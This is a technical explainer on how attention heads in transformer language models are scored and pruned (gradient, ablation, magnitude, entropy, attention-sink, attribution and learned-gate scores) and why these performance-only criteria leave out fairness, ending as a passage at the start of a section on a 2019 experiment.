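# Pruning attention heads by importance: what the scores optimise and why they leave out fairness

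## Attention heads, pruning and two meanings of fairness

Attention-head pruning shrinks a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, by removing some of its attention heads. Each layer of a transformer contains several of these heads, which work in parallel to mix information between the words of a text. Engineers give each head an importance score and remove the heads with the lowest scores. The smaller model needs less memory and often runs faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that they could remove many heads from trained models for translation and sentence classification with little or no loss of accuracy.

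The usual importance scores estimate how much a head contributes to the model's performance on its task. They contain no term for how the model treats different groups of people. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) try to correct this omission in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*. Whether the omission does harm depends on what the removed heads were doing.

### What an attention head computes

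A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each vector has 512 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the running total the residual stream.

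Their example of why a token's vector should depend on other tokens is the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" refers to the chicken, but it would refer to the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". A model that processes text from left to right reaches "it" before the adjective, so a useful vector for "it" at that point should contain information from both "chicken" and "road".

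An attention head does this mixing with three weight matrices of its own. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each token:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query belongs to the token whose vector the head is updating. The key belongs to a token that might be relevant to it, and the value is what that token will contribute. The head compares query and key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

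$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and very large scores would make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, where its gradients are too small to train on. Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes this less likely. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. If "chicken", "road" and "because" were the only candidates and had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

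The head then adds up the values in those proportions, $\text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The output projection matrix $W^O$ maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream.

The original transformer has eight heads in each attention layer, and each works with vectors of length 64. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer's output as a concatenation: place the eight results end to end, which gives a vector of length 512, and multiply by one large $W^O$. For pruning, a different way of writing the same thing is more useful. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut $W^O$ into one block per head. With $H$ heads, and dropping the token index,

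$$[\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_H]\, W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_h W^O_h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Att}_h(x)$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the vector that head $h$ contributes. The two forms are exactly equal. Every head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and no head in a layer needs the output of another head in that layer. Michel and colleagues could therefore put a switch on each term:

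$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The number $\xi_h$ is the mask variable of head $h$. When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the formula describes the original layer. Setting one of them to 0 removes only that head's term from the sum. Researchers do this in ablation, where they turn a head off and measure what changes. Michel and colleagues also differentiate the model's error with respect to $\xi_h$, which gives them an importance score without turning any heads off.

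### Masking, deletion and the kinds of pruning

Masking a head does not make the model smaller. The head's weights stay in memory, and a simple implementation still computes $\text{Att}_h(x)$ before multiplying it by zero. To save memory or computation, an engineer has to delete the head's columns in the query, key and value matrices and its rows in the output matrix. In the original transformer, these are four blocks of 512 × 64 weights, or 131,072 per head.

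A model with some heads masked computes the same function, apart from rounding, as a model with those heads deleted. Masking experiments are therefore good evidence of how a pruned model will behave, including how it will treat different groups, but not of how fast it will run. Michel and colleagues measured speed separately by deleting half the heads of BERT, an early transformer for language-understanding tasks. The pruned model ran about 17.5% faster when it processed 16 or 64 examples at a time. With one example at a time it ran 1.9% faster, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The gains are modest partly because attention accounts for only about a third of BERT's parameters, so deleting half the heads removes roughly a sixth of the model.

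Head pruning is a form of structured pruning, which removes whole components such as heads, layers, or complete rows and columns of a weight matrix. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero wherever they seem to matter least. According to Zayed and colleagues, structured pruning tends to give faster models but do more damage to performance. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) explain in *Prune, Update and Trim* that current chips and programming libraries are built for dense matrices, so a matrix full of scattered zeros takes nearly as long to multiply as a full one. Deleting a head leaves smaller matrices that are still dense, so they are faster to multiply.

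In many current models, the heads are no longer fully separate. In grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed in *GQA*, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the model loads fewer keys and values from memory each time it generates a token. *HydraHead* (2026) describes this as the predominant design in modern large language models. The layer's output is still a sum over query heads, as the equations in *TransMLA* (2025) show, so the mask variable works as before.

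Grouping makes a difference when heads are deleted. If four query heads share a key-value head and an engineer deletes one query head, the shared keys and values have to stay for the other three. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues therefore remove a key-value head together with all the query heads that depend on it. They know of no earlier head-pruning method that handles grouped-query attention, and much of the evidence on head pruning comes from older models without grouping.

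### Loss, perplexity and calibration data

A pruning method needs a number that says how well the model is doing. For language models the basic one is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$: zero for a certain and correct prediction, and larger the less likely the model considered the right answer. The loss on a text $w_1, \ldots, w_T$ is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

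$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at probability 0.44, and then with "the" at 0.77. If the text does contain those two words, the losses are 0.82 and 0.26, the average is 0.54 and the perplexity is about 1.7. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that divided its probability evenly among four tokens each time would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, but a pruned model normally keeps its original tokenizer, so comparisons before and after pruning are sound. For a classifier, the loss has the same form, with the correct label in place of the next token, and researchers usually report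 accuracy alongside it.

Each of these numbers is an average over a body of text. Calibration data are the examples on which a pruning method computes its importance scores. Michel and colleagues used all or part of the training data. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web text, and then also tested the pruned models on two other collections to see whether the choice of heads still worked on a different kind of text. C4 is not a neutral sample of English, since it seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and its makers filtered out sentences containing words on a list of offensive terms.

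### Group gap and stereotype bias

Jurafsky and Martin list two ways a language model can be biased. It can exhibit gendered and racial stereotypes, or it can perform worse on language from or about certain groups. Discussions of pruning often use "fairness" to cover both, but they are different properties and require different tests.

A group gap is a difference in the model's loss or accuracy between groups of people. For example, developers use toxicity classifiers to filter abusive text out of training data, and Jurafsky and Martin report that these classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. These errors make the classifiers less accurate for some writers than for others.

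Stereotype bias is a model's tendency to link a group with a stereotyped trait or role, regardless of how accurate the model is. Zayed and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a higher probability to "she is a nurse" than to "he is a nurse". The bias is the difference between the two probabilities, since neither sentence is an error in itself.

A model can have a group gap with no stereotype bias. Suppose its loss per token is 2.0 on newspaper English and 3.0 on text in African American English, which means perplexities of about 7 and 20. The model works much worse for the second group of writers. But it might still give each job and character trait the same probability whichever group a sentence mentions, so a stereotype test would find no bias.

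A model can also show no gap in loss between groups and still reproduce a stereotype. Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at probability 0.8 and "he" at 0.2, and reverses these probabilities for "The engineer said that". On text in which half the nurses and half the engineers are women, the pronoun loss in sentences about women is 0.22 for nurses and 1.61 for engineers, an average of 0.92. In sentences about men the two losses swap, so the average is also 0.92 and the group gap is zero, although the model still favours "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers.

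The overall loss is also an unreliable guide to the stereotype. On that balanced text, a model that gives "he" and "she" even odds would have a loss of 0.69, lower than the stereotyped model's. On text in which 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the engineers are men, the stereotyped model's loss falls to 0.50, for both women and men, while the even-odds model's stays at 0.69. Someone choosing by loss alone would therefore pick the even-odds model on the first text and the stereotyped one on the second.

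The choice of heads to prune is open to the same problem. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues, for instance, look for the key-value heads whose removal leaves perplexity lowest, and their rule uses no other quantity. In performance-based pruning like this, the criterion refers to loss, accuracy, perplexity or a stand-in for them, and it has no fairness term. Whether such pruning makes bias worse, makes it better or leaves it about the same is an open question, and the answer may depend on how bias is measured. If the lowest-scoring heads supply a stereotype, removing them would reduce that bias. If they help mainly with a dialect that is rare in the calibration data, removing them would widen the performance gap between groups while average perplexity hardly changed. The same cut could do both, or very little of either. Zayed and colleagues use a third measure, the toxicity gap, which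 concerns how unevenly toxic a model's text is when it writes about different groups.

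## How a head's importance is scored

To rank heads for removal, an engineer needs an estimate of how much the loss would change without each one. Ablation measures this directly, but every head needs its own run over the calibration data, so ranking the heads once in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 runs. Michel and colleagues replaced these runs with an estimate for all heads at once. It needs only one forward and one backward pass over the data, which takes no more compute than training on the same data.

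### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues define the importance of head $h$ as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\partial \mathcal{L}(x) / \partial \xi_h\,\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The derivative is the head's sensitivity, which is how fast the loss changes as $\xi_h$ moves away from 1, its value in the intact model.

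A Taylor expansion connects this derivative to removal. It approximates a function near a point from its value and slope at that point. For this purpose $\xi_h$ can take any value, not only 0 or 1. Starting from $\xi_h = 1$ and keeping only the slope term gives

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 0) \approx \mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 1) + (0 - 1)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

Removing the head therefore changes the loss by about $-\partial \mathcal{L}(x)/\partial \xi_h$. If the derivative is negative, removal should raise the loss on that example. If it is positive, removal should lower it. The score drops the sign and averages the sizes. (Nothing in the derivation depends on $\mathcal{L}$ being the loss. Any differentiable quantity would do, including a measure of bias.)

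The chain rule turns the derivative into something that ordinary training software already computes. Head $h$ affects the loss only through its term $u = \xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x)$ in the layer's sum. A small change in $\xi_h$ moves $u$ along the direction of $\text{Att}_h(x)$, so the derivative is the inner product of $\text{Att}_h(x)$ with the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$. In the intact model $u$ is simply $\text{Att}_h(x)$, which gives

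$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

A head's importance score uses the inner product of the head's output, from the forward pass, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, from the backward pass. A text of many tokens gives the head one output vector per token, so the score sums the inner products over all tokens before taking the absolute value.

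Suppose a head's output has only two entries and the head is scored on two inputs. On the first input, the output is (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1). The inner product is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.1. On the second input, the output is (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2). The inner product is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.2. The score is the average of the absolute values of the two inner products, 0.15. The signed average is −0.05, so removing the head should raise the average loss by only 0.05.

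If both gradients had the opposite sign, the inner products would be −0.1 and 0.2, and the signed mean would be +0.05. To first order, the model would then do slightly better without the head, but the head's score would still be 0.15.

### Why the sign has to go

Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial" because, without it, large positive and large negative contributions from different examples would cancel out. In a fully trained model, they would cancel completely.

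The reason lies in the output weights. Since $\text{Att}_h(x) = \text{head}_h W^O_h$, multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying every weight in $W^O_h$ by $\xi_h$. The sensitivity therefore has a second form, a sum over those weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{w \in W^O_h} w\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right] = \sum_{w \in W^O_h} w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}\right]$$

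Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) write the head score in this weight-times-gradient form in *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss, and at an exact minimum the average gradient of every weight is zero. Each weight-times-gradient term therefore averages to zero over the training data, so the signed mean is zero for every head, whether or not the model needs it.

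Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changes this result. If training minimises the average loss plus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum w^2$, the average gradient of a weight at the minimum is $-\beta w$, and the signed mean becomes $-\beta \sum w^2$. This is negative for every head, and ranking heads by it would mean ranking them by the size of their output weights. Real training also stops short of an exact minimum, and calibration data may differ from the training data, so a measured signed mean need not be exactly zero, but it is still a poor basis for ranking heads.

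Pruning researchers met this problem long before transformers. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) treated the slope as zero and used the second derivative, the curvature of the loss. They estimated the damage from removing a single weight $w$ as $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2\, \partial^2 \mathcal{L}/\partial w^2$. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) returned to the slope to prune feature maps, the image-network counterpart of heads. They pointed out that although the slope term averages out to zero after training, its values on individual examples are not zero. If those values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. In their experiments, pruning by absolute differences in loss gave better accuracy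 than pruning by signed ones. Their score was also 30 times faster to compute than their own implementation of Optimal Brain Damage, though they concede that a better implementation might greatly narrow the gap. Michel and colleagues describe their head score as equivalent to the one Molchanov and colleagues used.

The gradient score measures how widely a head's effect varies from example to example, which is different from the expected rise in loss. A standard result in statistics partly explains why the score still works. For a loss of the form $-\log p$, the mean squared derivative equals the mean second derivative when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data. A head with widely scattered derivatives therefore tends to have high curvature, which is what Le Cun and colleagues wanted to measure. The match is only approximate in a real model, and taking $\xi_h$ from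 1 to 0 may be too large a step for curvature to predict the rise in loss accurately.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) prove in *Entropy Meets Importance* that masking a set of heads in a layer raises the average loss by at most the sum of their gradient scores plus a curvature term. A low score is therefore some assurance that removing a head won't raise the average loss much, as long as the curvature term is small. Because this is only an upper bound, a high score is not evidence that removing the head would do harm.

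Removing an attention head can improve a model's performance. Michel and colleagues masked, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. They measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human reference translations. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those raised the score. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) defines a signed sensitivity, which separates supportive heads from potentially harmful ones, and an importance score equal to its absolute value, which loses that distinction.

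### Normalising within a layer

Michel and colleagues do not compare raw scores across the whole model. They follow a recommendation of Molchanov and colleagues, who found that the scale of some raw scores varies with a layer's depth, and divide each score by the combined size of all the scores in its layer:

$$\hat{I}_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} I_j^2}}$$

where $j$ runs over the heads of the same layer. Suppose one layer has two heads with raw scores of 3 and 4, and another has two with 0.03 and 0.04. After the division both layers have scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The ranking now treats the weaker head of each layer as equally dispensable, even though one of them has a raw score a hundred times higher. If the difference in scale was an accident of depth, this is a correction. If the first layer really does matter more, the division has thrown that fact away.

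A head's score also depends on how evenly sensitivity is spread across its layer. In a layer of 16 heads with equal sensitivity, each head scores 0.25. If one head has nearly all the sensitivity, it scores almost 1 and the other 15 score almost 0, so pruning removes those 15 early.

Researchers also disagree about which weights should represent a head. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) computes a first-order Taylor score from the query, key and value weights and their gradients. This approximates removal more loosely, because setting a head's query weights to zero only makes its attention scores equal. The head would then spread its attention evenly over the text and still add a vector to the residual stream. Only the value and output weights scale the head's contribution directly. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) computes its score from the norms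 of gradient matrices and recomputes it after each removal, because removing a head changes the gradients of the others.

### Masking heads and measuring the result

Single-head ablation avoids the approximation by removing one head at a time and measuring the change directly. The change has a sign, so heads whose removal helps are pruned first. The perplexity rule of Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues is a score of this kind.

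Measuring a head's importance directly, by ablation, has done worse than estimating it from gradients in two comparisons. Michel and colleagues got better pruned models from the gradient score than from ablation results. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, likewise found that ranking heads by the change in accuracy was the weakest of three methods on BERT. This is probably partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. Hao and colleagues used 200 examples, so accuracy could change only in steps of half a percentage point, and many heads will tie or differ by one answer that was right by chance.

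Ablation can also misjudge heads that do the same job, and more data would not fix this. Removing either of two such heads does no harm, but removing both may do a lot. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, accounts for such overlaps by averaging a player's contribution over different combinations of the other players. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies a pairwise version to GPT-2, an early language model with 144 heads. Removing 20% of the heads at random raised perplexity by 34%, to about 38, while removing those with the lowest Shapley scores did less damage. When 12% or fewer were removed, random pruning sometimes did better. The paper compares the method only with random pruning, so it is unclear whether the extra work gives better results than a gradient score.

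Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding version of ablation in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They mask each head in turn and measure the average rise in loss on reasoning problems: school mathematics, multi-step common-sense questions, and science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. The calibration set has 128 or 256 problems of each type. Because masking a head occasionally makes the loss jump on a few examples, they split the set into three or five parts and take the median.

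They then rescale the scores to factors between 1 and 10, multiply the size of each weight by its head's factor, and zero the weights with the smallest products. This is unstructured pruning guided by a head score. They do not remove the lowest-ranked heads entirely because query heads share key-value heads in the models they used, which makes whole-head removal awkward, and a trial version that did remove heads was brittle.

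With 20% of weights removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the causally guided model scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge, against 81.1% for the intact model and 43.9% for Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size times the size of the inputs they receive. On the mathematics problems, it scored 65.4%, below Wanda's 72.1%. At 50% sparsity, it was much worse than Wanda as a general language model, with a perplexity of 428 against 56. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to their crude treatment of the feed-forward layers, which receive the average factor of the heads beside them.

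In a side experiment that may be more instructive, they computed the same scores on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems. Perplexity after pruning was similar, but performance on mathematics and science questions tended to be worse. They present this as a direction, not a measured effect. Still, one would expect it of any score of this type, since the score measures a head's importance only on the kinds of example in the calibration set.

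### Weight magnitude

The scores that take the least compute use no data. Magnitude pruning ranks a head by the size of its weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares, assuming that small weights have little effect. Le Cun and colleagues were already trying to move beyond the idea that "magnitude equals saliency". Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, called the idea naively plausible and warned that pruning by magnitude often eliminates the wrong weights.

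Weight size was a poor guide to which attention heads could be removed from BERT. Choi and colleagues pruned the model by several criteria and averaged its scores over eight language-understanding tasks. The intact model scored 86.8. With half the heads removed, it scored 79.5 when they were chosen by gradient score, 69.8 when they were chosen at random, and 63.2 when they were the ones with the smallest weights. Even at 10% pruning, removing the heads with the smallest weights gave 72.4, compared with 85.7 for random choice.

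Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, keep the idea of scoring from weights alone but look for outliers. For the query, key and value matrices of a layer, they compute the size $r_i$ of each row. For the output matrix they use columns. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of those sizes within the matrix, each row contributes

$$\text{exc}(r_i) = \max\bigl(0,\; r_i - (\mu + z\sigma)\bigr)$$

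and a head's score is the sum over its own rows and columns. The default is $z = 2$. If the rows of a matrix have an average size of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a row of size 1.25 adds 0.05 to its head's score and a row of size 1.15 adds nothing. Heads with typical weights therefore score zero and go first. The assumption is that a head with unusually large weights has a specialised function. Where query heads share a key-value head, they split its score equally.

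How well this method works depends heavily on the model. With 12.5% of heads removed, OPT-6.7B had a perplexity of 18.5 on Wikipedia text, compared with 28.5 for a gradient baseline. On LLaMA-3-8B the baseline did better, with 11.1 compared with 20.4, and when 50% of heads were removed the figures were 48 and 7,227. Raising $z$ to 2.5 reduced the 7,227 to 283, but the same change more than doubled the perplexity of Mistral-7B.

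The comparison calls for caution, partly because its gradient baseline is not quite the score of Michel and colleagues. The baseline adds up absolute values for individual weights, whereas in their score contributions within a head can cancel. The baseline's results on Mistral-7B are also odd, with a perplexity of 93.6 after removing 12.5% of heads but only 13.3 after removing 25%. Removing more heads should not normally lower perplexity that much, and all the experiments used a single random seed.

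### Attention patterns

Another family of scores is based on how a head distributes its attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Computing these scores requires running text through the model, but not correct answers or gradients. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, define a head's confidence as its largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and excluding attention to the end-of-sentence marker. A confident head is therefore one that usually puts most of its weight on one token. Serianni and Kalita (2023), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, use "confidence" for a slightly different score computed from the head's output, and "softmax confidence" for the one computed from attention weights.

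Entropy is calculated from all of a head's attention weights $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ as $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39, and one with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. Scores in this family usually treat concentrated attention as a sign of importance, on the theory that a head with a clear target is doing something specific.

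Voita and colleagues used confidence to study heads, not to prune them. Confidence agreed reasonably well with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to the prediction, but the most important head in the first layer had low confidence. That head attends to the rarest words in a sentence, and pruning by confidence would probably have removed it.

Choi and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They point out that the gradient score depends on a head's output and its gradient, so a head with focused attention and a head with diffuse attention can have the same score. In BERT they found heads with low gradient scores that attended strongly to the words that decide whether a review is positive. Their combined importance-entropy score is

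$$\text{HIES}_h = c\,\hat{I}_h + (1 - c)\,(1 - \hat{E}_h)$$

where $\hat{I}_h$ and $\hat{E}_h$ are the gradient score and the attention entropy, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets the mix. A head survives if the loss is sensitive to it or if its attention is concentrated.

On the eight BERT tasks, the gain over the gradient score alone was negligible with 10% of heads removed (86.5 against 86.4) and moderate with 50% removed (81.4 against 79.5). The paper's headline improvements of 15.2% in quality and 2.04 times in stability both come from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, with 50% of heads removed. Choi and colleagues also tune $c$ separately for each task and pruning level. The gradient score has nothing to tune, so some of the advantage may come from the tuning.

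There is a further problem with rewarding concentrated attention, which is that the target may be meaningless. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Many heads deal with this by putting most of the weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, turn it into a pruning score, the average attention weight that a head gives to this first marker:

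$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha_{t,0}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. Unlike the other scores, a high value here marks a head for removal. Sok and colleagues computed it on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they masked heads one by one, those with high sink scores consistently had almost no effect on accuracy, at least in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing some high-scoring heads did reduce it.

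The sink score and the entropy half of the combined score can rate the same head in opposite ways. A head that gives 97% of its attention to the first marker has very low entropy, which counts as focus and raises its combined score, but its sink score makes it one of the first to be removed. Voita and colleagues avoided a similar problem by excluding the end-of-sentence marker from their definition of confidence.

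At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B averaged 64.1% accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests after sink-based pruning, compared with 64.8% for the intact model and 59.4% after pruning with a structured version of Wanda. Accuracy fell more on open-ended tasks. Qwen3-4B dropped from 86.1% to 31.7% on school mathematics, although the other pruned versions did worse. Which method did better could also depend on the metric. With Llama-3.1-8B at 25% pruning, the sink method kept more accuracy than Wanda (63.1% against 57.2%) but had nearly twice the perplexity. Sok and colleagues did not compare the sink method with a gradient score.

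They measured how far two methods agree about which heads to remove by dividing the number of heads both methods removed by the number that at least one of them removed. The result was between 0.10 and 0.13 on three models for sink scores and weight magnitude, and between 0.22 and 0.45 for sink scores and Wanda. Two engineers who both prune for performance, at the same ratio, may therefore remove largely different heads. If those heads also differ in what they do for particular groups or stereotypes, the two pruned models could differ in bias as well.

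### Attribution

Attribution methods divide up a model's prediction among its parts. The gradient score looks at the slope only in the intact model, and a head's effect may change considerably on the way from full strength to zero. Hao and colleagues follow it along the way. They scale all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values and add up the gradients they meet:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt$$

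Here $A_h$ is the matrix of the head's attention weights, $A$ collects the matrices of all heads in the layer, $F$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The result is one number for each pair of tokens. A 20-step sum approximates the integral. A head's importance is the largest of these numbers for each example, averaged over 200 held-out examples.

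In one example, BERT's attention weights were high on the marker that separates two sentences, but those connections received little attribution. The prediction depended mainly on a link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. This is more evidence against judging importance by attention weights alone.

Attribution worked about as well as the gradient method for choosing which heads to prune. Its clearest advantage came under extreme pruning on MNLI, a task with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another. With only 10% of heads left, accuracy was about 60% with attribution and about 40% with the gradient method, which is not far above chance. However, Hao and colleagues' formula for the gradient method uses attention weights where Michel and colleagues use the head's output, so they may have compared attribution against a weaker variant.

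They also found that a head's importance depends on the task. Scores from different datasets about entailment and paraphrase correlated strongly, but different heads were important for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Michel and colleagues had found something similar with ablation. The effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 between two datasets for the same task.

### Learned gates

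All the scores so far come from a model whose weights stay fixed while the heads are ranked. Voita and colleagues let training decide. They multiply each head's output by a gate $g_i$, much like a mask variable, and continue training with a penalty on the number of open gates. A count of open gates has no useful gradient, since it jumps from one whole number to the next. They therefore make each gate random. Its distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 but has extra probability at exactly 0 and exactly 1, and training can adjust that probability smoothly. The objective becomes

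$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. By the end of training, nearly every gate is almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so the engineer can delete the heads whose gates are closed.

Voita and colleagues started from a trained translation model with 48 encoder heads and at first gated only those heads. They froze the decoder, the part that writes the translation, to keep it from compensating for the lost heads. For English to Russian, the model needed only ten encoder heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on one large collection of texts. It needed only four to stay within 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler.

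They then gated all 144 heads. On the first collection, BLEU was 29.6 for the full model, 29.4 with 58 heads left and 28.9 with 26 left. Models they trained from scratch with equally few heads did worse, scoring 28.4 in the smallest case. So the remaining heads are useful partly because they were trained alongside the others.

The encoder heads that lasted longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. As other heads were removed, some of these functions moved, and heads that had tracked position began to track grammar as well. A gate's final value therefore doesn't measure what the head did in the original model, because the model changes while the gates are closing. The method requires additional training on the task, but it chooses a set of heads that work together, whereas the other scores mostly measure each head's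 importance with all the rest still in place.

The table lists the data each score needs and the property that pruning by that score should preserve. None of these properties refers to a group of people.

| Score | Data needed | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score (Michel and colleagues) | Task examples, with gradients | Low loss, through sensitivity on each example |
| Single-head ablation | Task examples, one run per head | Accuracy, loss or perplexity |
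| Causal attribution (Sheth and colleagues) | 384 to 768 reasoning problems, repeated runs per head | Low loss on reasoning problems |
| Weight magnitude | None | Large weights |
| Magnitude profile (Dewage and colleagues) | None | Unusually large weights |
| Confidence or entropy | Text without labels | Concentrated attention |
| Importance-entropy (Choi and colleagues) | 32 examples with gradients, plus tuning | Low loss and concentrated attention |
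| Attention sink (Sok and colleagues) | Test questions, no gradients | Attention to tokens other than the first |
| Attribution (Hao and colleagues) | 200 labelled examples, gradients at 20 steps | Probability of the correct label |
| Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Training data and further training | Low training loss with few heads |

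## From a ranking to a smaller model

Once every head has a score, an engineer still has to decide how many heads to remove, in what order, and whether to update the scores along the way. Most methods follow some version of this loop:

1. Compute an importance score for every remaining head on the calibration data.
2. Sort the heads by score, within each layer or across the whole model.
3. Mask the lowest-scoring head, or a batch of them.
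4. Measure the model's performance.
5. Stop if performance has dropped too far or enough heads are gone. Otherwise go back to step 1 and rescore, or to step 3 and continue down the old list.

Finally, the engineer deletes the masked heads and may train the smaller model briefly to recover some of the loss. With half the heads masked but not deleted, Dewage and colleagues measured speed changes ranging from a small slowdown to a gain of about 3.5%.

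The loop is a shortcut that avoids testing every possible pruned model. Each of $N$ heads can be kept or removed, so there are $2^N$ possibilities. That is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for BERT, which has 144 heads, and about $2 \times 10^{308}$ for a model with 1,024 heads. Fixing the number of heads to remove hardly helps, since there are still about $10^{41}$ ways to remove 58 heads from BERT.

A faster search would remove one head at a time and test every remaining head before each removal. Ranking all the heads this way takes 10,440 test runs for BERT and 524,800 for the model with 1,024 heads. Sorting once by gradient score takes a single pass over the calibration data, but the engineer has to assume that the scores stay accurate after many heads have been removed.

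### The 2019 experiment

Michel and colleagues tried this on two models. The first was an English-to-French translation model with three kinds of attention: within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder, which gives the decoder information about the source sentence. Each kind has six layers of 16 heads, for 288 heads in all. The second was BERT, trained further on the entailment task MNLI.

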